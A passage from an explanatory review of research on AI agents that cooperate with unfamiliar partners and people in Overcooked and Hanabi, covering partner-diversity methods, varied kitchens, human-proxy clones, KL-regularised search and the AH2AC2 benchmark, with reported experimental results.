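Suppose two partners each reach a fork where both routes are equally good. If both always go left, the average policy always goes left and H is 0. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, the average policy is 50–50 and H is about 0.69. H is also about 0.69 if each partner chooses at random every time, so the bonus can't distinguish partners that follow different conventions from partners that follow none.

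Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the average entropy of the individual partners from H(π̄), which gives 0.69 for the two conventions and 0 for the two indecisive cooks. By this measure of variety, MEP's partners were only slightly more varied than FCP's (0.336 against 0.309, averaged over the five layouts). In Forced Coordination, two of MEP's eight partners behaved almost identically.

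A person may enjoy fetching plates or dislike carrying onions, even if this lowers the score. Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) imitates such preferences by giving each training partner a different private reward, which adds or subtracts points for events in the kitchen. The final agent trains with a selection of these partners and is rewarded only for the real score. It can't see their private rewards, so it has to adapt to what they do. The HSP agent that Biswas and colleagues tested still couldn't use onions that a partner left on the counter.

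GAMMA trains a generative model on recorded games. The model compresses a player's behaviour into a short list of numbers (16 in Kang and colleagues' version) and learns to reproduce the behaviour from them. Choosing new numbers produces new partners, including some whose behaviour falls between the recorded styles. The final agent trains with these generated partners.

### Unfamiliar situations

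Gessler and colleagues argue that much of the trouble agents have with strangers in Overcooked comes from situations they have never seen, so these methods may not work mainly by preparing an agent for other people's conventions. A partner may follow the same plan as the agent's training partner but arrive two timesteps later, and that can be enough to make the agent fail.

They illustrate this with a variant of Hu and colleagues' pet game. Alice now presses one of several buttons, and each button lights one of two bulbs, odd-numbered for one animal and even-numbered for the other. Bob can always tell the animal from the bulb's number, so the players don't need a convention about which button to use. But a Bob trained in self-play sees only the bulbs that his own Alice tends to light, and fails with an Alice who prefers another button. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random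 gets a perfect score with everyone.

To test the idea in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in self-play but changed how their games began. At ten points during training, they let every pair of agents play together and saved every tenth state of the kitchen. Each agent then resumed training only with copies of itself, but started from a randomly chosen saved state, so it practised in situations that other agents had created.

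| Layout | Cross-play, standard | Cross-play, saved states | Self-play–cross-play gap, standard | Gap, saved states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

The other two standard layouts had hardly any gap to close. Gessler and colleagues conclude that standard Overcooked mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar states, and is therefore a poor test of zero-shot coordination.

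That conclusion fits Forced Coordination better than Coordination Ring, where more than half of the gap remained. Coordination Ring is also the layout where the cooks most obviously need a convention. The saved states also came from games between the same agents that later met in the test. A designer preparing an agent to play with an unknown person would have less to work with. Gessler and colleagues did not test these agents with people.

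FCP's results fit both explanations. An untrained partner is unskilled, but it also blocks passages and leaves things in odd places, so the agent sees many more kitchen states. This could be why the checkpoints made such a large difference.

### Recipes that only one cook can see

Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 so that practice in more situations would not be enough. A sign shows which recipe to cook, but only to a cook standing near it, and delivering the wrong soup can cost points. The new layouts differ in how the cook who knows the recipe can pass it on:

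- In Grounded Coordination, she can pay points to press a button that displays the recipe to her partner. Self-play pairs save the points by inventing a code, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter.
- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no button, but the game signals when a delivery is correct. Strangers could use this to work out a code during the game.
- In Demo Cook, she can only start cooking the right recipe and let her partner see which ingredients she uses.

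The table gives average scores in the simpler layout of each kind. The last four columns are cross-play scores.

| Layout | Self-play agents with training partners | Self-play | Saved states | Other-Play | FCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Practising from saved states helped a lot in Demo Cook but did not produce a positive score in the other two. FCP did best in those two but still scored far below what self-play agents achieved with their training partners. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small set of FCP partners and suggest a larger one might help. In the larger layout of each kind, no method averaged more than 62 points in cross-play. A fixed policy can't solve the Test-Time layouts, because the agent has to learn the partner's code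 while playing.

### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

If unfamiliar situations are the main problem, varied kitchens might work as well as varied partners. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tested this with a method called Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC). The agent plays only with copies of itself, but in a wide range of kitchens M. It maximizes

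E_m∼M [ J_m(π, π) ],

where J_m is the score in kitchen m. Jha and colleagues wrote two programs that can generate billions of solvable tasks. The kitchens differ in where the onions, pots and serving areas are, so a route memorised in one is of little use in the next, and the agent has to learn more general ways of working with a partner.

Jha and colleagues report that these agents cooperated with people and with agents trained by other methods, including in kitchens they had never seen. They argue this challenges the common view that self-play can't produce good partners for strangers.

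Later experiments suggest that training in varied kitchens doesn't remove conventions altogether. Zhang and colleagues used a small game in which two agents score by standing on the same one of two goals. CEC agents coped well when the goals moved to new places, but they scored lower with an agent they hadn't trained with. The researchers also found different habits among a set of agents trained across many kitchens. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some set off clockwise with an onion and others anticlockwise.

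### Varying both

Zhang and colleagues therefore combined the two ideas in Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first trained agents in self-play across many generated kitchens and kept early, middle and late checkpoints of six of them, which gave 18 partners. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again in many kitchens, to maximize

E_m∼M, ρ∼P [ J_m(π, ρ) ].

Jha and colleagues had already tried such a combination without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a second task, predicting the next state of the game. To predict it well, an agent must anticipate its partner's move as well as the effects of its own. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without the prediction task.

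In simulation, CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard layouts, although it had never trained in them and most competitors had trained in each one separately. It also did best in 100 newly generated kitchens, where agents trained in a single kitchen failed. In the game with two goals, it scored about twice as much as CEC when both the partner and the positions were new.

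The result also counts against the idea that more varied partners are always better. CECP's partners scored 0.299 on Zhang and colleagues' measure of variety, slightly less than FCP's and much less than the 0.429 of CoMeDi, a method designed to produce partners with different conventions. But CECP also differs from these methods in its kitchens and prediction task, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

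### Blocking states and steering teams

Kang and colleagues get different habits out of partners in a single kitchen by penalising them for entering particular states. If a partner loses points for walking along one side of a counter, for example, it has to learn to go the other way round. The partner's reward becomes

r̃ = r − α Σ 1 / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε),

where s′ is the state it has just reached, the sum runs over the blocked states s̃, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The penalty grows as the game gets closer to a blocked state. A single network plays all these partners and receives the blocked states as input, so the method doesn't need to store a large population.

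The main agent plays half of its games with a copy of itself and half with a partner that avoids blocked states. The main agent earns the normal reward and isn't given the partner's blocked states. Blocking an essential state, such as picking up a plate, would make the partner useless, so the program estimates how much each block lowers the score and gradually stops using the most harmful ones.

The average cross-play score over the five layouts was 278.6 points. It fell to 126.4 without the partners that avoid blocked states and to 144.8 without the copies. Kang and colleagues chose the size of the penalty and the number of blocked states for each layout based on that layout's results, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is.

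Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that an agent should also learn which kinds of teamwork are worth encouraging. Their method, Influence-Based Team Steering (IBTS), first trains five teams. Besides the game's reward and a diversity bonus like MEP's, an agent earns a bonus when its action makes a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely within the next four timesteps. A second network then learns to estimate, from the last 20 timesteps, how closely the current play resembles that of each team. The quality of the current play is

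Q = Σₘ p(m) S(m),

where p(m) is the estimated resemblance to team m and S(m) is that team's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The final training rewards increases in Q over ten timesteps. Suppose there were only two teams, with scores of 0.9 and 0.4. If the resemblance to the better team rises from 30% to 60%, Q rises from 0.55 to 0.70, and the agent gets half the difference, 0.075, as a bonus.

The benefit was clearest in Pipeline, a layout where items must pass through several hands before the team scores. In simulation, IBTS scored 231.7 there with two cooks, compared with 198.8 for MEP, and 148.3 with three cooks, compared with 126.6. It also averaged 186.9 points with partners run by a language model given different personalities, ahead of GAMMA (158.6), MEP (133.7) and FCP (110.6). In the two-cook version of Asymmetric Advantages, where rewards are easy to find, ordinary self-play scored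 slightly higher than IBTS.

### Which gains hold with people

All three of the 2026 methods went through tests with human partners:

| | State blocking | IBTS | CECP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 30: ten alone with the AI, 20 in pairs with it | 73 |
| Games per person | 35 | 9 | 6 |
| Length of a game | 60 seconds | 400 timesteps, no time pressure | 200 timesteps |
| Layouts | the five standard ones | Forced Coordination, Pipeline, Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit |
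| Compared with | self-play, FCP, MEP, GAMMA, CEC, E3T | MEP, GAMMA | FCP, MEP, CoMeDi, PACE, CEC |
| Scores with people | highest in all five layouts | significantly higher in two of six settings | significantly higher than every competitor |

(E3T trains an agent with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random. PACE rewards an agent for identifying its partner.)

CECP's advantage with people is the best evidence so far for varying partners and kitchens together. Participants played in layouts that FCP, MEP, CoMeDi and PACE had trained in but CECP had not. They also rated CECP as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way than the others. In the 100 generated kitchens, however, CECP played only with artificial partners. CECP also had a prediction task that CEC lacked, so the human scores don't show how much of its lead over CEC came from its training partners.

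The gains from IBTS were less consistent. In Pipeline, people playing as the AI's only partner averaged 251.4 points with IBTS, compared with 217.0 with MEP and 173.7 with GAMMA. In Forced Coordination, teams of two people and one AI scored 479.1 points with IBTS, significantly more than the 435.1 with MEP and 423.0 with GAMMA. Sheng and Paleja report no significant advantage in the other four combinations of layout and team size, including Pipeline with three cooks, where IBTS had led in simulation. With only ten people or ten pairs in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The game also waited for everyone to choose a move, which removed the time pressure that makes Overcooked hard.

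State blocking led both in simulation and with people, but its lead was much smaller with people. The human figures below are average deliveries per one-minute game. Kang and colleagues' breakdown doesn't include CEC.

| Method | Average cross-play score | Soups delivered with people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | 1.2 |
| FCP | 224 | 1.4 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |
| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
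| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |

The methods rank very differently in the two columns. E3T and MEP had the lowest cross-play scores but came second and third with people. FCP came second in cross-play, but with people it scored barely higher than self-play. The Asymmetric Advantages layout strongly affects the cross-play averages, but E3T and MEP would still be behind FCP and GAMMA if it were excluded.

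FCP's poor result here doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier experiment with 114 people. Kang and colleagues took FCP's first checkpoint a third of the way through training, so it had no untrained partners, and the original experiments had shown that checkpoints were essential. Their version of CEC may also have been weaker than the original, because they list only the five standard layouts in its settings. Neither Kang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested the other's method, so we can't tell from their experiments whether people would do better with state blocking or with CECP.

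## Building models of human players from recorded games

Researchers can record people's games and train a model to imitate their play, whereas Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to play with people without using any human data. The model can serve as a training partner, taking a person's place during reinforcement learning, which needs far more games than volunteers could play. In one of Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, an agent needed over seven million timesteps with artificial partners, or 17,500 games of the usual length. The model can also serve as a test partner, or human proxy, which lets researchers compare many agents cheaply and under the same conditions.

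The simplest way to build the model is behavioural cloning. A neural network receives what a player could see and learns to predict what the player did. Training minimises the average of

−log π(a | h),

where a is the action the person took after history h. The loss is 0.69 if the network gave that action a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. The finished network, or clone, can then play the game itself.

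An agent should not be tested with the same clone it trained with, because it may have learned to exploit that clone's quirks. Testing with a second clone doesn't fully solve this, since clones built in the same way may share quirks. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), which introduced GAMMA, therefore uses only human partners to assess agents that trained with a clone.

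### Clones from 76 recordings

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They discarded incomplete recordings and those in which the pair scored below about what one person could manage alone. That left 76 recordings, each about 1,200 timesteps long. There were 16 each for Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, 17 for Asymmetric Advantages, 15 for Counter Circuit and 12 for Forced Coordination.

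For each Overcooked layout, "On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" split the recordings into two random halves and trained a clone on each, one for training agents and one for testing them. Each clone was trained five times, and the pair chosen had a test clone that scored slightly higher than the training clone, because clones were expected to play a little worse than the people they copy.

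Because there was so little data to learn from, the researchers gave the clones 64 hand-picked numbers, such as the relative positions of the partner, the nearest onion and the pots, instead of a full map of the kitchen. The clones still got stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that made a clone act at random after three timesteps in the same place. Most clones scored about as well as an average person in the first three layouts, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

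Researchers still use these recordings. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues used about 30% of them to build the clones of human players for their tests. For the Forced Coordination layout, that was three recordings.

### A best response to the clone

Once the clone's policy is fixed, the clone is part of the environment, so finding a best response to it is an ordinary single-agent problem. Carroll and colleagues solved it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much the policy changes at each update. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let the clone earn all the points. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to games with the clone. They didn't need to do this in Forced Coordination, where an idle agent earns nothing.

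They compared this agent with a self-play agent and with one from population-based training, in which several agents practise together and the program regularly replaces the weakest with an altered copy of a better one. Both did very well with their training partners, but with the test clone they struggled to match a plain clone's score in the same seat. The best-response agent did much better, though not as well as an agent that had trained with the test clone.

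The researchers also tried planning in the two layouts where it was computationally feasible. The planner did badly with the slower test clone when it expected its partner to move optimally. It did well when given the test clone's exact policy as its partner model, but much worse when given the training clone's policy, so an imperfect model of people could be a poor basis for exact plans even though it was good enough to learn from. To keep the calculation manageable, every player had to act without randomness, and the planner and the test clone often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game.

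### Sixty people in five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk, each of whom played all five layouts with one kind of agent. The best response to the clone scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). It beat both in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. In some layouts, a person and this agent scored significantly more than two people did.

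The agent was more flexible than the agents it was compared with. In Asymmetric Advantages, it used both pots, depending on the situation. In Coordination Ring, it kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to a finished soup, but usually adapted to the person's route when carrying onions.

The agent trained with a cloned model of human play had a smaller advantage on Overcooked layouts where the model or the training was weak. The clones for Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit were poor models of people, so the agent learned to play with a partner who behaved differently from a real one. On one side of Asymmetric Advantages, reinforcement learning worked badly and the agent left most of the work to the clone.

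The statistical result also depends on which games are included. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, including many in which people seemed to be testing the agent's limits, for example by getting in its way. With those games included, the advantage over population-based training remained significant, but the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). Reviewers of the paper noted that the error bars overlapped in most layouts and that the fixed order of layouts could have introduced learning effects. One asked for larger studies in more varied environments.

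The clone-trained agent's lead over self-play agents was smaller with people than with the test clone. Carroll and colleagues suspect the lead shrank because people adapt. A person can learn an agent's fixed route and stay out of its way, while the clone keeps playing as before. Tests with the clone may therefore make self-play agents look worse than they would be with people. An agent trained with a clone also gets no practice with a partner who learns. The researchers improved the agents' training settings after the human study but reran only the simulations, so the human and simulated results are not exactly comparable.

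The clone may also help because it acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so the agent encounters more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the main reason, because population-based training should also make agents more robust, but agents trained that way failed too. They acknowledged, however, that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and suggested training one agent on many layouts. The later success of Cross-Environment Cooperation and of saved starting states makes this explanation more plausible than it seemed in 2019.

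### Why clones break down

A clone learns only from situations that people got into. Suppose it makes a move that no person would make on 2% of its team's turns. A two-player Hanabi game lasts about 65 turns, so the chance of at least one such move is 1 − 0.98⁶⁵, or 73%. The game is then in a situation that may be unlike anything in the recordings, where the clone is more likely to make another mistake, which can take the game even further from what people did.

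Models trained to imitate human players can play badly together even when they learn from a great deal of data. Dizdarević and colleagues trained such clones on tens of thousands of three-player Hanabi games in which people averaged 22.94 points. When these clones played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in 66% to 76% of games. Two-player clones, which had more data and only one partner to follow, did so in 11% to 18% of games.

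A clone can also outscore the people it copies. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) cloned players of mixed skill who averaged 15.88 points in two-player Hanabi. The clone averaged 19.72 when paired with a copy of itself. It always took the action to which it assigned the highest probability, which probably kept it from repeating many of the players' occasional blunders.

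Unfamiliar situations cause a different problem when the clone is a training partner. The recordings don't show how people would respond to a move that nobody makes, so the clone's response is arbitrary. Reinforcement learning may find a strange move that makes the clone do something useful but would confuse a person. Hu and colleagues trained an ordinary best response to their clone, and the pair averaged 23.19 points. They took this high score as a sign that the agent might be exploiting the clone's flaws.

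Better imitation may improve cooperation. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) presents MIMIC, a model that uses simulated inner speech to guide its imitation of people. Paired with a human proxy in Overcooked, MIMIC scored 151.8 points in the Cramped Room layout and 227.6 in Asymmetric Advantages, while a simpler imitation model scored 115.8 and 215.8. Because the proxy was also a model, these scores don't establish that MIMIC cooperates better with people.

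### A penalty for departing from human play

A clone can learn to recover from its mistakes by playing more games and receiving the ordinary reward. But with reward alone, it may gradually replace human conventions with its own. Human-regularised training prevents this by penalising the new policy π for moving away from the clone's policy π_BC. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

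D_KL(π_BC ‖ π) = Σₐ π_BC(a | h) log [ π_BC(a | h) / π(a | h) ],

which is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability. Suppose the clone would hint 70% of the time, discard 20% and play a card 10%. A policy with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% has a divergence of only 0.03. One that plays a card 90% of the time and splits the rest equally has a divergence of 1.90.

Dizdarević and colleagues start from the clone, let it play with copies of itself, and minimise

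L = (1 − λ) L_RL + λ D_KL(π_BC ‖ π).

L_RL is the reinforcement-learning loss, and λ ranges from 0, where only the game's reward matters, to 1, where only similarity to the clone matters. The agent learns from the reward how to handle situations that the recordings don't cover, while the penalty for differing from the clone discourages it from inventing signals that a human partner wouldn't understand.

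Eight two-player agents were trained from the same clone to measure the effect of λ. Each played 5,000 games with a copy of itself. The last column shows how often an agent's most likely action matched the human player's in games not used in its training.

| λ | Perfect games | Games with zero points | Human actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 0% | 32.7% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 0% | 43.3% |
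| 0.08 | 27.0% | 0% | 57.1% |
| 0.13 | 32.0% | 0% | 60.5% |
| 0.20 | 36.4% | 0% | 63.4% |
| 0.30 | 31.3% | 0.1% | 65.6% |
| 0.50 | 25.6% | 0.4% | 66.3% |
| 0.70 | 23.3% | 2.3% | 66.8% |

The clone predicted 67.4% of human actions and averaged 19.53 points in self-play. All eight agents scored higher than the clone in self-play, and the agent with λ = 0.13 had the highest average, 23.42. But the agents with λ at 0 or 0.01 did badly when paired with the clone, so starting from human play was not enough to preserve human conventions. With a very large λ, the agent kept some of the clone's tendency to lose all its lives.

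### Search that stays close to human play

Hu and colleagues used a similar idea in piKL3, a three-step method for two-player Hanabi. They started with about 240,000 games from Board Game Arena, a website for playing board games online, and did not filter out weak players. After cloning these players, they improved the clone with search. As in SPARTA, the program estimates the final score Q for every possible action. It then chooses actions with probability

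P(a) ∝ π_BC(a | h) exp( Q(a | h)/κ ),

where a larger κ keeps the program closer to human play. (The paper calls this number λ, but it works differently from the λ above.)

Suppose the clone would choose hint A 60% of the time and hint B 40%, and search estimates their values at 18 and 19 points. The program chooses B 42% of the time at κ = 10 and 64% of the time at κ = 1. An action that the clone would take only 0.1% of the time would have to be worth 6.4 points more than hint A to become equally likely at κ = 1. Search can therefore correct a poor choice between two ordinary moves, but it rarely picks a move that people wouldn't make unless the benefit is very large.

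The three steps are:

1. Model players of different skill. The researchers generated 250,000 games with κ centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10, and trained a new imitation model on them. It averaged 21.81 points with a copy of itself at the most human-like setting and 22.66 at the strongest. Generating the games took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.
2. Train a best response to this model. During training, the agent picks the action with the highest Q + 0.1 log π_BC, so when two actions are almost equally good, it chooses the more human one.
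3. Search again during real games. The program stays close to the best response unless search reveals a serious mistake. This protects it when a person does something unlike the games it trained on.

### Piloting the method with strangers and experts

Hu and colleagues recruited 56 people with different levels of experience. Each played one game with piKL3, one with an ordinary best response to the clone, and one with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. The order was random and nobody could chat. The researchers hid the partners' identities, and the agents paused before difficult moves to seem more human. Lost games scored zero.

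| Participants | Number | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners | 17 | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate | 23 | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| Everyone | 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that piKL3 was a better partner than the human experts for this mixed group. The two averages differed by 2.6 points, but their standard errors were 1.5 and 1.3, so the evidence is not strong. The difference between the two agents was not significant.

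The results by skill level are more informative, though the groups are small. Human experts played excellently with other experts, who know the same few sets of conventions, but much less well with beginners. Skill at Hanabi is evidently not enough to play well with a stranger, even when both players are human. The agents had learned from a broader group of players.

In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games and knew which one they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points with piKL3 and 21.21 with the ordinary best response (p = 0.097). They got perfect scores in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the best response (p = 0.058). Both differences favour piKL3, but neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level. The researchers could not collect enough human games to test the three steps separately, so we don't know how much each contributed.

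### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Other researchers did not have access to Hu and colleagues' models and recordings. To give researchers a common test, Dizdarević and colleagues created the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, or AH2AC2. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player Hanabi games from hanab.live and trained two human proxies for each number of players. Each proxy began as a clone and then trained in self-play using the KL penalty, with λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

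The researchers released 3,079 of the games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, but kept the proxies private so that nobody could train an agent to exploit them. Entrants register their experiment and receive a key that lets them play one set of 1,000 games with the proxies online. They can also enter an optional contest to predict human actions in unreleased games.

The self-play stage made the proxies much more reliable than the clones. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, and the three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21. None lost all its lives in more than 0.34% of games.

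Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways whether the proxies still played like people:

- They paired proxies with the original clones. One three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with its copies but 18.92 with two proxies, which suggests that they shared conventions. An agent trained from the same clone without the penalty averaged only 6.93 with two proxies.
- They tested how well the proxies predicted human actions. The two-player proxies' first choice was right 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones' (about 67%). The person's action was among their top four choices 95% of the time.
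- They compared two averages from the proxies' games with those from the human games. One was how much players knew from hints about the cards they played, and the other was how often they gave a hint when they could. The figures were almost identical.
- They examined one game move by move. The proxies followed the community's conventions on 88% of moves, and most of the errors looked like a person applying the wrong convention.

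These checks support the claim that the proxies resemble the recorded players, but none involved a live human partner. The first compares one model with another, and players with very different conventions could have the same two averages. Predicting the next action in a human game also doesn't test what a proxy does after an agent has led it into an unusual situation.

### The leaderboard

The table gives the initial results, which the AH2AC2 project page also lists. The prediction loss is the average of −log π(a | h) for human actions in two-player games, so lower is better. Agents that used human data had only the released games, except in the last two rows.

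| Agent | Two players: mean | Median | Prediction loss | Three players: mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | 1.33 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Cloning, then self-play with the KL penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 16 |
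| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | – | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | – | 14.38 | 18 |
| Cloning | 2.12 | 0 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *Best response to a clone of the full data* | 22.59 | 23 | 5.00 | 18.80 | 19 |
| *Human proxies* | 22.76 | 23 | 0.54 | 20.86 | 21 |

(DeepSeek-R1 is a language model, and it played 100 games instead of 1,000.)

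The best two-player entry, Off-Belief Learning, used no human data and scored 1.6 points more than a best response to a clone trained on the released games. Human data still helped when there was enough of it. The same kind of best response gained 3.2 points when its clone was trained on the full collection. Researchers have not yet found a way to get that benefit from about a thousand games.

Predicting people's actions and playing well with them were quite different skills. Among the agents limited to the released games, the clone predicted human actions best but scored worst. The agent trained as a best response to a clone had the second-highest score but predicted human actions very poorly, because it had learned how to play with a human-like partner, not what a person would do in its place.

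Other-Play's median of 19 is much higher than its mean of 13.91, which suggests that it usually cooperated well but sometimes lost all its points. The ranking also depends on how the researchers built each agent. They used a published, already trained network for Off-Belief Learning. Their Other-Play agent and their best response to a clone used simpler networks with no memory of earlier turns. They trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent. A better version of any of these methods might rank higher.

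### What the proxies leave out

All the games used to train the proxies follow the H-Group conventions, a system published by the hanab.live community. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players combine the system's techniques differently, so the recordings still contain a variety of styles. But they cover a narrow part of the human population. The two-player games averaged 23.09 points, compared with 15.88 in Hu and colleagues' unfiltered collection, and none scored zero.

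Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, found evidence that players bring these conventions with them instead of working them out together. They measured a convention gap, which is how much less often plays fail than the literal information predicts. The gap was +22.1 points even for pairs who had played together only once in the data and rarely appeared in it otherwise. An agent could score well with the proxies because it suits H-Group players and still do badly with a newcomer who doesn't know the system.

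Models of the community's players may also miss some of its conventions. In a two-player version of the finesse, a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card that no hint has pointed to. Fukushima and Puphal found 193 plays of this kind in which the hint named a colour. Based only on the literal information in the hints, 69.6% of these plays would be expected to fail, but only 5.7% did.

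They then trained a plain clone on 1,700 of the two-player games released for the challenge and measured its gap in different situations. The clone lost every game with a copy of itself, so they paired it with a level-5 Off-Belief Learning agent for 500 games.

| Situation | Gap for people | Gap for the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Playing a card after a colour hint about a different card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
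| Playing the newest card when no hint has pointed to it | +48.8 | −32.0 |

The clone learned the most common convention, which is to play the newest card immediately after a colour hint points to it. Its gap for this convention was +59.9, slightly higher than the level-5 agent's. It did not learn conventions that appear in only about 1% of plays. Like people, it sometimes played an unhinted card, but it did so at the wrong moments, and 95.5% of its plays of unhinted newest cards failed.

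The partner may explain some of this, because level-5 agents rarely give hints that refer to a different card. But a clone of level-5 play, trained on the same amount of data and paired with the same partner, had a gap of +2.6 for unhinted newest cards, so the partner can't explain all of it.

Fukushima and Puphal did not test the challenge's own proxies, which learned from far more games and then improved through self-play. More data probably helps, because when they cloned level-5 play from 1,858, 5,000 and 20,000 games, the correlation between the clone's pattern of gaps and the original's rose from 0.84 to 0.92 and then 0.97. The proxies may therefore have kept the rare conventions, but the challenge's two averages are too coarse to show whether they did.

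The proxies' policies are also fixed. They take the history of the current game into account, so an odd move by their partner can change what they do next, but they don't learn from one game to the next. The people in Carroll and colleagues' Overcooked experiments seemed to learn even during an episode. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies with people when they published the challenge, and they describe such a test as the ultimate validation. Until then, the leaderboard ranks agents by how well they play with models of H-Group players, and the ranking could differ with the players themselves.

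## Adapting to a partner during play

Most of the agents described so far, like the human proxies in the Hanabi challenge, have one fixed policy, which has to suit every partner. Some agents can adapt within a game or over a few games, much as a person will start fetching plates when she notices that her teammate never does. Such an agent needs a set of partner types, evidence about which type its partner is, a way to update its estimate, and a policy that depends on the estimate.

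### From a partner's actions to a response

A type is a lasting way of playing, such as a preference for carrying onions. It is broader than the current subtask, which Bayesian Delegation infers in Overcooked. A designer can list a few types by hand, or a network can place each partner at a point in a continuous space, as GAMMA does. The evidence is what the partner does in each situation. With a list of types k, Bayes' rule gives

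P(k | actions so far) ∝ P(k) ∏ₜ P(aₜ | hₜ, k),

where aₜ is the partner's action after history hₜ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that Hanabi players are either bold or cautious. When a single hint points to a card, a bold player plays it at once 80% of the time and a cautious one 10% of the time. The agent starts with a 30% probability that its partner is bold. It gives her a hint, and she plays the card. The new probability is

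0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%.

If she leaves the next hinted card alone, the probability falls to 43%. If she plays that one too, it rises to 96%.

The agent then uses this probability to decide how many hints to give. Suppose one hint about a playable card is worth 1 point with a bold partner and −0.5 with a cautious one, who wastes it by waiting. Giving two hints, so that she knows both colour and rank, is worth 0.4 with either. If p is the probability that she is bold, a single hint is worth 1.5p − 0.5 on average, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 60%. The agent should give one hint at 77% and two at 43%.

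For this last step, some agents keep a ready-made best response for each type of partner. Others give their estimate of the partner's type to a single network as an extra input, or use it to predict the partner's moves while searching ahead.

### Goodman's competition agent

A 2018 Hanabi competition had a mixed track, in which agents played with unfamiliar programs and had 40 milliseconds per move. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (Goodman, 2019) describes the winner, which models every teammate as following one of ten policies. These range from random play to a fairly strong policy that treats a hint about a single card as a sign that the card is playable.

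The agent starts out almost certain that its partner uses this strong policy, giving each of the other nine a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Goodman calls this choice rather arbitrary, but it worked better than equal starting probabilities, even when all the policies were equally common among the partners.

After each move by a teammate, a small neural network trained on 1,000 games between the ten policies estimates how likely each policy was to have made that move. Because these estimates can be wrong, the agent never lowers a policy's probability by more than a factor of a million after one move. Even if the most probable policy drops by that much every time, another policy needs at least three moves to overtake it. When the agent searches for its own move, it repeatedly draws a policy for each teammate according to the current probabilities and uses it to predict what that teammate will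 do.

Goodman's agent averaged 13.28 points in the mixed track, where agents played with strangers, according to *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (Canaan, Gao and colleagues, 2020). The runner-up, which followed a fixed list of rules, averaged 12.85. In the track where agents played with copies of themselves, the two scored 20.57 and 17.52 respectively. Goodman's agent was the stronger player even when it had no stranger to identify, so its small lead in the mixed track doesn't show that trying to identify its partners helped.

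### Why zero-shot agents adapt slowly

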